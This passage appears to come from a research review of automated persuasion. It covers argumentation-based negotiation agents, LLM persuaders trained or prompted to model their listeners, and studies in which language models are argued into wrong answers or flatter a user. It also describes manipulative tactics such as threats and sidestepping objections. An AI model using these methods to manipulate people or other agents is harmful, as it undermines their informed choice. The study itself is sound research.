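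The agent making a proposal tries to identify the recipient's winning value, which is the value promoted by the argument for acting that the recipient would accept once both agents had presented all their arguments. This may not be the value the recipient ranks highest, because there may be no good argument for any action that promotes that value. For a given goal, an agent has at most one winning value.

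The proposer gives each value a score from 0 to 1, according to how likely it thinks that value is to be the winning one. It puts forward an argument that promotes the highest-scoring value it can appeal to, and lowers that value's score if the recipient doesn't agree. The size of the reduction depends on what the proposer still has in reserve:

| Arguments for acting that appeal to the same value | Objections to any action | Change in score |
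|---|---|---|
| Some left | Some left | Subtract 0.1 |
| Some left | None left | Subtract 0.2 |
| None left | Some left | Subtract 0.4 |
| None left | None left | Set to 0 |

The recipient may have refused only because it prefers another action. Unused objections therefore matter: if the proposer has a decisive one against that action, the value the proposer appealed to might still prevail.

In Black and Atkinson's example, two agents plan their Saturday. The proposer ranks company first, then a short distance, then variety, then money. The recipient has the opposite ranking. The proposer guesses that the recipient is much like itself, and scores company at 1, distance at 0.9, and variety and money at 0.8.

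The proposer first suggests a restaurant, for the company. The recipient objects that the restaurant is far away, so the score for company falls to 0.8. The proposer then suggests a picnic, because it would be nearby. The recipient objects that they had a picnic recently, and the score for distance falls to 0.7. (By the rule in the table it should fall to 0, since the proposer has no more arguments from distance and no objections, but the next move can be the same either way.) Money is now tied for the highest score, so the proposer points out that a picnic is cheap, and the recipient agrees.

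The proposer persuaded the recipient without refuting the objection about variety. The two did have a picnic recently, but the recipient cares more about money than variety. The proposer found the argument that worked after two refusals. The proposer's own reason for wanting the picnic is still the company.

Black and Atkinson prove that two conditions together guarantee that the dialogue ends in agreement. The first is that some action would be acceptable to both agents given all their arguments. The second is that the proposer finds that action acceptable at some point when it has correctly identified the recipient's winning value. They don't show how often the scoring method identifies that value. The method only lowers scores, and Black and Atkinson acknowledge that a complete method would sometimes raise them. They chose the sizes of the reductions without data.

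Agreement also does not guarantee a good choice. In another of their examples, the agents agree on an action that neither would have accepted if they had pooled their arguments, though both would have accepted an alternative.

### When to give up

A counterpart model can also record what the other agent knows. *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues* (Black and Hunter, 2015) describes two such proposals from 2013. Hadjinikolis and colleagues use past dialogues to estimate the likelihood that an opponent who asserts one argument also knows another. In the proposal by Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, the agent has an uncertain model of its opponent, adds to it any argument the opponent makes or hears, and searches for the moves with the best expected outcome. According to Black and Hunter, neither group formally investigated how the method of updating the model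 affects who gets persuaded.

Black and Hunter model the counterpart in a very simple kind of dialogue. The persuader states its beliefs one at a time, in a fixed order. The responder believes everything it hears and honestly shows after each statement whether it is convinced. The persuader has a list of the sets of beliefs that the responder might hold, and uses the list only to decide when to stop.

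The three persuaders differ in how they use their model of the responder, which is a list of the sets of beliefs it might hold. An exhaustive persuader ignores the model and continues until it has nothing left to say. A basic persuader adds each of its own statements to every set on the list, and stops when no set could lead to success. A smart persuader does the same, but if the responder is still unconvinced, it also deletes every set that would have convinced the responder.

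When the list includes the responder's actual beliefs, all three persuaders succeed in the same cases, though the smart persuader may save time by recognising a hopeless case sooner. If the actual beliefs are missing, the smart persuader can fail where the other two succeed, and it never succeeds where either of them fails.

A sale with two selling points, a smaller case than the ones Black and Hunter use, shows how this happens. A buyer will take the drawing software if it knows that polygons are quick to draw and that the files open on the office printer. The seller thinks that the buyer either already knows the files open on the printer or has some private reason that rules out the software. In fact, the buyer doesn't know about the printer and has no such reason.

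The seller explains that polygons are quick to draw, but the buyer is still unconvinced. A smart seller reasons that a buyer who knew about the printer would have agreed by now, so this buyer must have the private reason, and gives up. A basic seller doesn't draw this conclusion, so it goes on to mention the printer and makes the sale.

The smart seller's deduction is valid, but it starts from a list of guesses that omits the correct one. The zeros in the family-camera estimate cause a similar problem. A persuader could guard against this by assigning some probability to all its guesses being wrong, and by asking questions. Black and Hunter cite separate work by Hunter in which the persuader improves its model by asking the opponent what it believes. Their own results are proofs about honest, trusting responders. A responder that pretends to be unconvinced could lead a smart persuader to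 delete the correct set.

### Language models that model their listeners

An LLM agent can connect a grandmother with an octogenarian without a fixed vocabulary. It is less clear whether it will find out what its listener wants and then use the answer. Researchers discuss this ability as "theory of mind", the attribution of beliefs, desires and other mental states to others.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compares human persuaders with o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. In its task, MindGames, the persuader has to work out another party's beliefs and desires and get them to change their behaviour. The humans did 11% better, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). o1-preview did better than the humans in a second version, which needed a similar amount of planning but gave the persuader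 the other party's preferences.

o1-preview's weakness seems to have been in finding out its counterpart's preferences, since it could plan well enough once it had them. Moore and colleagues suggest that people have an implicit causal model of others, and so know to ask them what they prefer. Language models have improved greatly since o1-preview, so the gap between them and people may have closed. The comparison still shows that a persuader can be bad at building a model of its counterpart even if it uses one well.

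#### Training a persuader to use a listener model

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) built the listener model as a separate component. Their persuader is a small language model with 3 billion parameters, the numbers set by training. Its task is to make another language model, the listener, agree with a controversial claim that the listener initially opposes. Before each turn, the system adds two things to the persuader's instructions: a list of three likely objections, which the persuader generates itself, and a prediction of how strongly the listener currently agrees with each objection, on a five-point scale. A small classifier makes this prediction from the text of the conversation.

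Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so Han and colleagues ask the listener about both. If *s* is its agreement with the claim and *s*′ its agreement with the opposite, each from 0 to 4, the combined score is

S = 0.5 + (s − s′)/8,

which runs from 0 to 1. A listener that scores the claim at 3 and its opposite at 1 gets S = 0.75.

They then train the persuader by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn rewards more likely. When agreement rises, the reward is the increase divided by the largest increase that was still possible. Going from 0.50 to 0.75 earns a reward of 0.5, as does going from 0.75 to 0.875.

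The most useful comparison is with the same persuader trained by reinforcement learning but without a listener model. The table gives the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, after each side has spoken three times. The averages combine three collections of topics and are calculated from Han and colleagues' reported results.

| Persuader | Listener used in training | Two unfamiliar listeners |
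|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 13.4 |
| Qwen, trained without listener model | 14.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen, trained with listener model | 19.2 | 16.6 |
| Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Llama, trained without listener model | 19.0 | 23.1 |
| Llama, trained with listener model | 23.8 | 24.6 |

Modelling the listener improved results by 4 to 5 points against the listener used in training, but by only about 2 points against the others. In separate comparisons for each listener and collection of topics, the listener model improved the result in all six with the familiar listener and in seven of the twelve with unfamiliar ones. The Qwen persuader did worse with the listener model on all three collections when the listener was Llama 3.1. The persuader had evidently learned some things specific to its training listener. Even so, the Qwen persuader with its listener model averaged 17.5 points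 over all listeners, against 12.5 for GPT-4o, a much larger model with no special training for the task.

Further tests with the Qwen persuader and its familiar listener show which part of the listener model mattered. A persuader trained with only the list of objections gained 11.9 points, less than the 14.7 gained with no listener model. Adding predictions of how much the listener believed each objection raised the gain to 19.2, and replacing those predictions with the listener's actual answers raised it only to 19.4. So the list helped only when the persuader also had information about how much this listener believed each objection.

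The persuader also had to learn to use this information. When Han and colleagues gave the same objections and predictions to models without the training, GPT-4o's average rose from 10.2 to 11.7, but the untrained Qwen model's fell from 8.4 to 8.2. Simply prompting GPT-4o to think longer raised its average to 12.1.

Training also changed the persuader's style. The trained persuader looked for common ground, conceded points and answered objections before the listener raised them more often than the untrained model did, and it relied less on rhetoric and social appeals. The listener model therefore helped the persuader both to refute objections and to persuade without refuting. The listener model's advantage also grew in longer conversations. After ten turns, the Qwen persuader with the listener model was 10.6 points ahead of the one trained without it.

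#### Adding a listener model by instruction

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *MA²P*, report much larger gains without any training. Their system divides the persuader's work among several modules, each with its own instructions to a language model. One module infers the listener's beliefs and desires from the conversation, another turns these into a specific plan for the next message, and a third writes it. In one example, the listener wants to save time and believes that online resources are enough. The system offers a short weekend session and suggests comparing live feedback on a writing sample with feedback from an online tool.

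Before the conversation starts, the system also chooses a general strategy from a list based on psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence, such as appealing to authority or to what other people do. It picks the strategy that has succeeded most often in the same domain, such as health or finance, and adds to that strategy's count after each success.

Zhang and colleagues tested five language models as persuaders, with and without the system, on 525 scenarios from 35 domains. Each conversation lasted at most four turns. The persuaders succeeded in 45% to 53% of scenarios without the system and 66% to 80% with it. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, rising from 45% to 79%.

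These figures don't show how much of the gain comes from modelling the listener. In the main ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see what it contributes, Zhang and colleagues took out the choice of strategy based on past successes. GPT-4o-mini then succeeded in 66% of scenarios, so the remaining modules accounted for 21 of the 34 points. But those modules include planning and memory as well as the inference of beliefs and desires. Measuring what that inference contributes would require testing a version that lacks only that part.

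It is puzzling that instructions alone achieved so much here and so little in Han and colleagues' experiments. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated listener specific beliefs and desires, so a persuader that discovered a worry about cost could mention insurance. Han and colleagues asked their persuaders to shift opinions on controversial topics, where they may have had no practical obstacle to remove. The measures also differed, since one group counted successes and the other measured changes in agreement.

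Neither group measured whether its persuader changed a person's mind. In the MA²P experiments, GPT-4o-mini played the listener in every conversation and also judged whether the persuasion had succeeded. Two students compared 400 pairs of conversations and generally preferred those produced with the system, but they were reading arguments addressed to someone else. In Han and colleagues' study, human experts read 100 conversations and estimated the listener's final attitude. Their estimates matched the attitude the listener reported 78% of the time. This is evidence that the reported attitudes fit the conversations, but it doesn't show how a human listener would have responded.

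Having a single listener also affects what the MA²P system learns from experience. GPT-4o-mini's success rate as a persuader rose from 66% with no past cases to 73% with 100 and 79% with 500. The system files its successes by domain, as lessons about what works in health or finance, but they all involved the same listener, so some of the lessons may be specific to GPT-4o-mini. A persuader that met many listeners could check this by keeping separate records for each, as Debenham proposed for buyers.

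## Persuading without refuting

In a car sale that Sierra and Debenham describe, the buyer wants a car that suits a family, and the seller says that a model named the LandMonster is great value. The buyer objects, "My grandmother could not climb into that." The seller learns something about the buyer's criteria from this, but also has to answer the objection. One way is to refute it, by claiming that the grandmother is more agile than the buyer thinks or that the car is easy to get into. Sierra and Debenham's seller instead leaves the objection undisputed and looks for something good to say about the car on the same criterion, such as "It's been voted No 1 for children." A smarter seller, they suggest, would stay closer to the objection and say that the car's height gives a comfortable ride over rough ground, which old people like.

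If the buyer then takes the car, the seller has persuaded her without refuting her. The seller won her agreement by adding reasons that matter to her, and her objection still stands. She may still believe, correctly, that her grandmother will never get in. Only her overall view of how well the car suits a family has changed.

### Why not attack the objection?

Sierra and Debenham argue that, except in cases of plain logical contradiction, whether one argument attacks another depends on the receiving agent's private circumstances, which that agent is unlikely to disclose in full. The remark about the grandmother counts heavily against the car if she rides with the family every Sunday, but very little if she lives abroad. A seller that knows only what the buyer has said cannot tell which is true, so they conclude that the notion of attack is of little use to such a seller.

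This is a fair complaint about a seller that assumes it knows which arguments attack which. But support depends just as much on private circumstances, since the children's award is a reason to buy only if the family has children. Sierra and Debenham's seller estimates probabilistically which criteria the buyer uses, and it could estimate in the same way whether a remark attacks an offer. In Bench-Capon's framework, the buyer's values would determine whether the attack succeeds.

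The seller has a better reason to leave this objection alone. The buyer knows her grandmother and the seller doesn't, so a seller that disputes the grandmother's agility will probably lose the argument and annoy the buyer. The seller does know the car, so if the buyer had objected that it has no airbags when it has six, a correction would be the quickest and most useful reply.

### How the seller chooses a reply

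In the software version of such a sale, the buyer asks to see how to do something with the item, then rates the demonstration and comments on it. If the comment is unfavourable, the seller chooses its reply in four steps.

1. It finds the criteria that the objection touches. It knows which task it has just demonstrated, here getting into the car, and has estimates of which criteria that task bears on.
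2. It collects all its favourable statements about those criteria. Sierra and Debenham assume that it has a supply of them for every criterion and every kind of object.
3. It sets aside any statement too close in meaning to an argument that either side has already used.
4. From the rest, it picks the statement closest in meaning to the objection. If step 3 has left nothing, it picks the closest one from the whole collection, even if this means repeating itself.

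Write *u* for the objection, *M* for the statements collected in step 2 and *N* for those that survive step 3. The reply is then

*u*′ = the *x* in *N* with the smallest Sim*(*u*, *x*),

with *M* replacing *N* if *N* is empty. Sim* is a number that compares the concepts in one statement with the concepts in another.

Suppose the seller has three favourable statements about family suitability, and the only earlier argument is its opening remark about great value. The distances below are invented, and a distance of 0 means that two statements have the same meaning. The seller drops any statement that is no more than 0.2 from an earlier argument.

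| Statement | Distance from the objection | Distance from "great value" |
|---|---|---|
| Its height gives a ride that old people like | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| It's been voted No 1 for children | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| It costs a family little to run | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The statement about running costs is too similar to the seller's opening remark, so the seller drops it. Of the two remaining statements, the one about the comfortable ride is closer to the objection, so the seller uses that one.

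The formula gives this result only if Sim measures distance. Debenham prints the same formula but calls Sim a similarity measure. Sierra and Debenham use it both ways in a single paper, describing it as a measure of semantic distance but elsewhere taking its largest value to find the concept closest to a given one. If Sim were a similarity (one minus the distance, say), step 3 would keep the statements most like what the two sides had already said, and step 4 would pick the one least like the objection. In the example, the seller would drop the comfortable ride and reply that the car costs little to run, which practically repeats its opening remark and has nothing to do with grandmothers. The explanation in words, that the seller prefers fresh arguments close to the objection, shows that they intend a distance.

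Even with this correction, the rule compares only concepts and ignores whether one statement denies another. Suppose the seller's available statements include "Any grandmother can climb into it, using the fold-down step." This shares nearly all its concepts with the objection, so the rule selects it and the seller refutes the buyer after all. That is the best reply if the car does have a fold-down step, but it shows that the rule doesn't favour persuasion without refutation. Whether the seller refutes the buyer depends on which statements are available.

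A buyer who repeats her objection will also tend to get a less relevant reply the second time, because her first objection is now one of the earlier arguments and step 3 removes whatever is closest to it. The rule also leaves out how far a statement would raise the buyer's rating and how much weight she gives to the criterion, although the seller has been estimating what she cares about throughout the sale.

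### The five aims

Choosing a reply is one part of a larger programme. Sierra and Debenham give their approach to argumentation five aims, which in the car sale would be as follows:

1. Discover the buyer's key criteria, such as suitability for a family.
2. Model how she is applying them to the evidence. For instance, a high step lowers the car's rating on that criterion.
3. Influence how she rates the car on her criteria, as the remark about the children's award is meant to do.
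4. Influence how much importance she attaches to each criterion, perhaps by suggesting that safety matters more than price.
5. Introduce new key criteria when this is strategically useful, perhaps by asking whether she has thought about resale value.

The first two aims concern what the seller knows, and a seller could achieve both without changing the buyer's mind. The method for updating estimates serves these aims, and the rule for choosing a reply serves the third. Sierra and Debenham give no procedure for changing the buyer's weights or for deciding when to introduce a criterion. These tasks are probably the hardest to automate, because the seller would have to predict how the buyer will judge after the conversation as well as how she judges now.

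The last two aims also give the buyer less to check. She can look up whether the car won an award, but not whether safety should matter more than price.

### Weighing support against attack

Formal argumentation can represent the car sale if it includes support and degrees of strength. The framework in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) has both. Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before any replies. Other arguments can attack or support it, and a rule called DF-QuAD determines its final strength.

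The rule first combines the attackers into one number, *a*, and the supporters into another, *s*. A single attacker or supporter simply contributes its own strength. Two with strengths *v*₁ and *v*₂ combine to *v*₁ + *v*₂ − *v*₁*v*₂, so two attackers of 0.6 make 0.84. If the argument's base score is *b*, its final strength is

- *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) when the attack is at least as strong as the support;
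- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) when the support is stronger.

Suppose the offer of the car has a base score of 0.5 and the objection about the grandmother has a strength of 0.6. If the seller says nothing, the offer's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The table shows what happens with various replies (all the scores are invented).

| Seller's reply | Strength of the objection | Strength of the support | Strength of the offer |
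|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Attack the objection with an argument of 0.7 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Refute the objection completely | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Support the offer with an argument of 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Refute completely and add the support | 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Completely refuting the objection only restores the offer's strength to 0.5, where it stood before the buyer objected. Adding a supporting argument of strength 0.7 raises it to 0.55, even though the objection keeps its full strength. If the buyer accepts any offer above 0.5, the seller can therefore make the sale by adding the supporting argument but not by only refuting the objection.

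This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. When an offer faces one objection of strength *a* and has no support yet, a new argument of strength *r* offsets *r* of the attack if the seller uses it as support. If the seller uses it against the objection, it removes only *ar*, which is at most *r*. So under DF-QuAD the first argument is never worse as support than as an attack on the objection.

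Later arguments are different, because each new supporter adds less than the one before. If the offer already has support *s*, a further supporter of strength *r* adds *r*(1 − *s*), while using the same argument against an objection of strength *a* removes *ar*. Answering the objection is therefore better whenever *a* + *s* is more than 1. In the car sale, *a* + *s* is 1.3 after the seller has used its supporting argument of 0.7. Another argument of 0.5 would raise the offer from 0.55 to 0.63 if used as further praise and to 0.70 if used to answer the objection. By this calculation, the seller should now answer the objection.

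These results follow from how DF-QuAD weighs support against attack, and aren't evidence about how anyone responds to arguments. In Dung's framework, a single unanswered objection is enough to reject an offer, however many merits the car has. That is a better model of a buyer who must drive her grandmother to hospital every week, while DF-QuAD is a better model of one who would merely like to take her grandmother along sometimes.

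### Simulated exchanges of arguments

In a worked example from Rago and colleagues, support succeeds where attack fails. A machine and a person disagree about a claim, such as that a film is worth seeing. Each has private scores for the arguments it knows. The machine gives the claim a strength of 0.34, because it scores a criticism at 0.92 and a point in the film's favour at only 0.4.

The person could attack the criticism with an argument worth 0.6, but the machine has its own argument, also worth 0.6, supporting the criticism. The two cancel, so the criticism falls only to its base score of 0.8. The claim rises to 0.42, and the machine still rates the film as not worth seeing. The person could instead support the favourable point with an argument worth 0.5. This raises the point from 0.4 to 0.7 and the claim to 0.55, so the machine now rates the film as worth seeing. The weaker argument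 works because the machine has no argument against it.

To see whether such choices matter more generally, Rago and colleagues simulated exchanges between a "machine" and a "human", both of them programs. For each exchange they generated 30 arguments, with equal numbers of attacks and supports between them, and gave each agent 15 with random base scores. They kept only pairs of agents that disagreed about the main claim, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. In all the results below, the simulated human marked down every argument it learned from the machine by 0.2, to represent confirmation bias.

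In one-sided explanation, where the machine listed up to four direct arguments for its view and the human said nothing, the two reached agreement only 8.6% of the time. The table shows the results when they took turns. A "greedy" machine always puts forward the strongest argument on its side, while a "counterfactual" machine puts forward the argument that would most change the claim's strength. The last column is calculated from the reported rates.

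| Machine's strategy | Base score it gives to the human's arguments | Exchanges that end in agreement | Exchanges that end in agreement with the machine's original view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 18.8% | 15% |
| Greedy | 0.5 | 42.2% | 13% |
| Greedy | 1 | 55.5% | 11% |
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 48.4% | 20% |

A machine that gave more weight to the human's arguments reached agreement far more often, but mostly by changing its own position. It persuaded the human slightly less often. Choosing arguments by their effect increased both agreement and persuasion, and Rago and colleagues conclude that the strongest argument is not always the most effective one.

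The counterfactual machine did this without a counterpart model. It used its own scores to estimate each argument's effect, as if the human would weigh everything the same way. About half of its arguments (50.5%) were the best available for moving the human, compared with 37.5% for the greedy machine. An estimate of the human's scores might have helped it choose better arguments in the other cases, and Rago and colleagues mention modelling the human as future work.

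The simulations did not compare supporting moves with attacking moves, and each strategy used both. They also assume that two agents who know the same pair of arguments always agree on whether one attacks the other, an assumption Sierra and Debenham reject. Simulations that let agents disagree about this would be a fairer test of the case against attack.

### Earlier programs that argued from the counterpart's goals

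The idea of choosing arguments to suit the listener's priorities is older than Sierra and Debenham's work. In the 1980s Katia Sycara built PERSUADER, a program that mediates hypothetical labour disputes. If one side rejects a proposed settlement, the program can improve the settlement or try to change that side's view of it, as Sycara (1990) explains in *Dispute Mediation*.

*Persuasive Argumentation in Resolution of Collective Bargaining Impasses* (Sycara-Cyranski, 1985), an early account of PERSUADER, describes how the system chooses arguments. PERSUADER represents a company's goals as a tree. Profit is at the top, with lower production costs and higher sales beneath it as ways to achieve it, and so on down to wages and employee satisfaction. Each goal has an importance. When a company rejects a term of the contract, PERSUADER, as mediator, can try to change how important the issue is to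 the company or how the company assesses the proposed value. These two changes correspond fairly closely to Sierra and Debenham's fourth and third aims, respectively.

In the main example, a textile company called Yellow-Jackets refuses to let seniority decide promotions and layoffs. Without asking why, the mediator says that seniority raises morale, which makes the plant more efficient and lowers costs. The company then explains that some of its key employees are junior and would be laid off first. The mediator remembers a similar dispute and proposes exempting the key employees in exchange for extra job protection for union officials, and the company agrees.

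The mediator's first argument tries to persuade without refuting, and it fails. Its second move changes the proposal so that the company's objection no longer applies. This doesn't refute the objection, since the key employees really are junior. A car seller could do the same by offering to fit a step or by showing the buyer a lower car. Sierra and Debenham treat making counter-offers as a separate process from choosing arguments, so their rule for replying to an objection doesn't include this option.

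PERSUADER also ranks types of argument by their usual persuasive power. From weakest to strongest, they are appeals to principle, special circumstances, common practice in the industry, the listener's own past behaviour, self-interest, and threats. The ranking comes from studying many arguments used in labour mediation, and the paper reports no test of it. The top ranking of threats shows how easily knowledge of what a listener values can be used to coerce them.

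In *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998) put similar arguments into a formal logic of beliefs, desires, goals and intentions. They keep the last four types on PERSUADER's list and replace the first two with promises of a future reward and reminders of a past promise. In one of their scenarios, robots are collecting minerals on Mars, and one with skilful hands asks another to scan a dark area with its camera. The second robot refuses because helping would take time from its own digging. The first could threaten to smash the camera's lens, or offer to sort the second robot's samples so that the second carries less debris.

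Neither reply disputes that helping takes time, so both leave the objection unrefuted. The threat is still coercion, but in both replies the persuader draws on knowledge of how important the other agent's goals are to it. Kraus and colleagues stress that a persuader needs this knowledge, since a threat works only if it endangers an important goal.

*Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* (Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum, 2003) focuses on the reasons behind an agent's requests. It borrows the idea from a school of human negotiation that advises people to discuss their interests instead of their positions. For example, two children fighting over a banana can both be satisfied if one wants to eat the fruit and the other only wants the peel.

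Their car buyer asks for a station wagon at $10,000, and the seller refuses the price. The seller then asks what the wagon is for and learns that the buyer wants a big car. It points out that modern sedans are big too, and the two agree on a sedan at $10,000. The seller shows that a sedan would serve the buyer's purpose, without ever denying that a wagon would too.

Rahwan and colleagues accept that a buyer who wants a green car can reject every argument against green as a matter of taste. But a seller can still show that the goal is unachievable or doesn't serve its purpose, or offer an alternative. For example, a travel agent whose customer wants to fly with Emirates might mention a cheap upgrade on Qantas, which doesn't dispute the customer's reasons for choosing Emirates. Telling the customer that Emirates costs more than they think would be a refutation.

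Rahwan and colleagues classify the sedan reply as a way to attack a goal, because an alternative route to the same end makes the original one less necessary. On Sierra and Debenham's view, it looks like support for the sedan. When a buyer wants only one car, a reason for one option is indirectly a reason against the others, so whether an argument counts as support or attack depends partly on which proposal one focuses on. Whether a reply refutes an objection doesn't depend on that choice, since the buyer's reasons for liking wagons are still true either way.

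Rahwan and colleagues also describe a less attractive option for the seller, who has learned that the buyer wants a big car because he has a big family. The seller could tell the buyer that he seems young, and that being young is a reason not to have a big car. They explain that the seller does this because it is hard to argue with someone about the size of his family. If it works, the buyer goes home with a car that may be too small for his family, without the seller ever having mentioned the problem.

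### Does the seller owe an answer?

One could object that a reasonable arguer has a duty to answer objections. This duty is explicit in pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed at the University of Amsterdam. The theory describes an ideal discussion in which two people try to resolve a disagreement reasonably. Anyone who puts forward a view must defend it if the other person asks, may defend it only with arguments that relate to it, and must withdraw it if the defence fails. Under the theory, breaking any of these rules is a fallacy.

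By this standard, "It's been voted No 1 for children" is on topic, since it relates to whether the car suits a family, but it doesn't address the objection about the grandmother. The supposedly smarter reply may be worse. It offers a comfortable ride, which is only useful if the grandmother can get into the car, and the buyer has denied that she can. The reply sounds like an answer because it mentions old people and the height of the car, and the seller's rule picks it for this resemblance. A software buyer that judges relevance by comparing concepts, as the seller does, might mistake it for an answer.

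In the seller's defence, the two sides are choosing a car, and an objection to a car can be true without being decisive. Nearly everything worth buying has a fault that the buyer knows about and accepts. If the seller had to refute every objection or withdraw the offer, it could sell only cars without faults. The duty to answer makes more sense if one can also answer an objection by showing that other things outweigh it, for example, "No, she couldn't, but it's the safest car here for the children." This reply gives the buyer the same sort of supporting reason and makes clear what she is giving up.

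Sierra and Debenham's rule never has the seller acknowledge the objection. Whether this matters depends on how the buyer keeps track of the arguments. A buyer that scores the offer with DF-QuAD keeps the objection in the calculation at full strength, so if it accepts the offer, the merits have outweighed the objection by the buyer's own scores. A person might forget about the grandmother while hearing about awards and rough terrain, and an LLM agent might do the same in a long conversation.

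A seller could guard against this with little effort by listing the unanswered objections before the buyer signs and asking whether she still wants the car. The list would also show which objections rest on a minimum requirement, so that the seller could look for another car instead of praising this one.

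## What counts as having persuaded an agent

Persuasion can change what an agent says, believes or chooses. Suppose a buying agent doubts that some drawing software is easy to use, and the seller argues that it is. What the agent says has changed if it now says that the software is easy to use. Its belief has changed if it would give the same answer later, to someone else and in different words, and would rely on it in further reasoning, for instance when its principal asks how long a new colleague will need to learn the software. Its choice has changed if it buys the software when it otherwise would not have.

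Each of these can happen without the others. The buyer may tend to agree with whatever it has just read, and so say that the software is easy to use without believing it. It may believe that the software is easy to use and still refuse it over the price. Or it may buy the software only because this seller replied first.

Sierra and Debenham's agents store their beliefs as probabilities, so a researcher can look up whether a demonstration changed them. An LLM agent usually keeps no such record. It produces each reply from what it learned in training and the text in its context, including the conversation so far. A researcher therefore has to infer its beliefs from its repeated answers and its actions.

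When a language model changes its stated view, it is especially hard to tell whether it has been persuaded. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) describes as a tendency to shift towards a user's position whether or not it is correct. An agent that treats another agent's messages like a user's may agree with them for the same reason. The new view may also depend on the conversation that produced it, so the agent may go back to its old answer in a new conversation or when a long task pushes the argument out of view.

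### Open-minded or gullible?

Whether a change of mind is a good sign depends on what caused it. The table shows how often three imaginary agents give up their original answer.

| Agent | After good reasons | After bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 90% | 10% |
| Gullible | 90% | 90% |
| Stubborn | 10% | 10% |

To tell the discerning, gullible and stubborn agents apart, a researcher has to try both good and bad reasons on the same agent. The discerning and gullible agents both score 90% when an experiment uses only good reasons, and the discerning agent can't be distinguished from the stubborn one when it uses only bad reasons.

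A good reason for a factual claim is true, relevant and soundly reasoned, so nobody could refute it. A good reason for a choice must also bear on something the agent or its principal cares about.

### Changed statements

The easiest experiment is to ask an agent for its opinion, have another agent argue with it, and ask again. The tests of persuaders trained to model their listeners worked this way, and *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method in a framework for comparing models. One LLM agent argues for a claim over several turns, and another reports how much it agrees. Because any model can play either role, the framework measures both how persuasive a model is and how easily others persuade it.

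Some of the claims are matters of opinion, so nobody can score a change of stance on them as right or wrong. Others are misinformation, and models differed in how well they resisted it. Comparing the two kinds of claim doesn't isolate the quality of the reasons, because the topics differ too. Smith and colleagues add that the agents in this experiment were following assigned roles, so the results may reflect how well they follow instructions more than what they would do on their own.

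Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, checked whether such a score is evidence of persuasiveness in general. They adapted nine published tests, including Bozdag and colleagues' test of opinions, and ran them on the same fifteen models. In one test, the persuader tries to change a stated opinion. In others, it tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat or con another model into donating money.

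The nine rankings had little in common. The average correlation between the rankings from the eight reliable tests was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Refusals lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter, because some models refuse manipulative tasks and Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero. The kind of task seemed to matter more than the method of scoring, though they treat this as tentative because there were only eight tests. A model that is good at changing stated opinions may therefore be poor at getting the same listener to hand over money, or unwilling to try.

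#### Arguing for the wrong answer

Huang and colleagues studied the listener using questions that have a right answer. They took 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a remark is hateful, keeping only those that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. GPT-4o also wrote arguments for the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion, and the listener read up to four rounds of them.

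A model can reject an argument in its reply and still answer the question differently afterwards. Huang and colleagues therefore asked the original question again after each round and ignored the reply to the argument. They required a simple yes or no, and left this exchange out of the conversation so that it could not affect the next round. The table shows how often each model had not switched to the wrong answer after four rounds.

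| Listener | General facts | Medical research | Hateful remarks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 43% | 88% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 58% | 29% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 61% | 17% | 20% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 45% | 13% | 7% | 22% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 9% | 5% | 46% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 4% | 2% | 5% | 4% |

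For the smallest model, 82.5% of changes came right after the first round. But larger models were not always more resistant, since the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one. All six models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so we can infer little about current systems from these figures.

Some of the changes had nothing to do with the quality of the arguments. Telling GPT-4o-mini in its instructions that it had low self-esteem lowered its resistance to the same kinds of appeal by an average of 19 percentage points. That looks more like deference than a reassessment of the evidence. Asking models to report their confidence with each answer also lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Huang and colleagues had expected it to raise resistance, because people who keep stating their attitudes tend to hold them more firmly.

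Every argument in the study supported a wrong answer, so a low score is good evidence of gullibility, but a high score could come from a model that judges arguments well or from one that is stubborn. A model that never changed its answer would have scored 100%. Attempts to make models more resistant have the same problem. On a sample of questions that had tripped up some of the models, GPT-4o-mini resisted 60% of the time. Telling it to maintain correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments raised this to 95%, and further training on examples of resistance raised it to 98.6%. The retrained model still answered 94% of the questions correctly before anyone argued with it, but nobody tested whether it would accept a correction when it was wrong.

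### Changed beliefs

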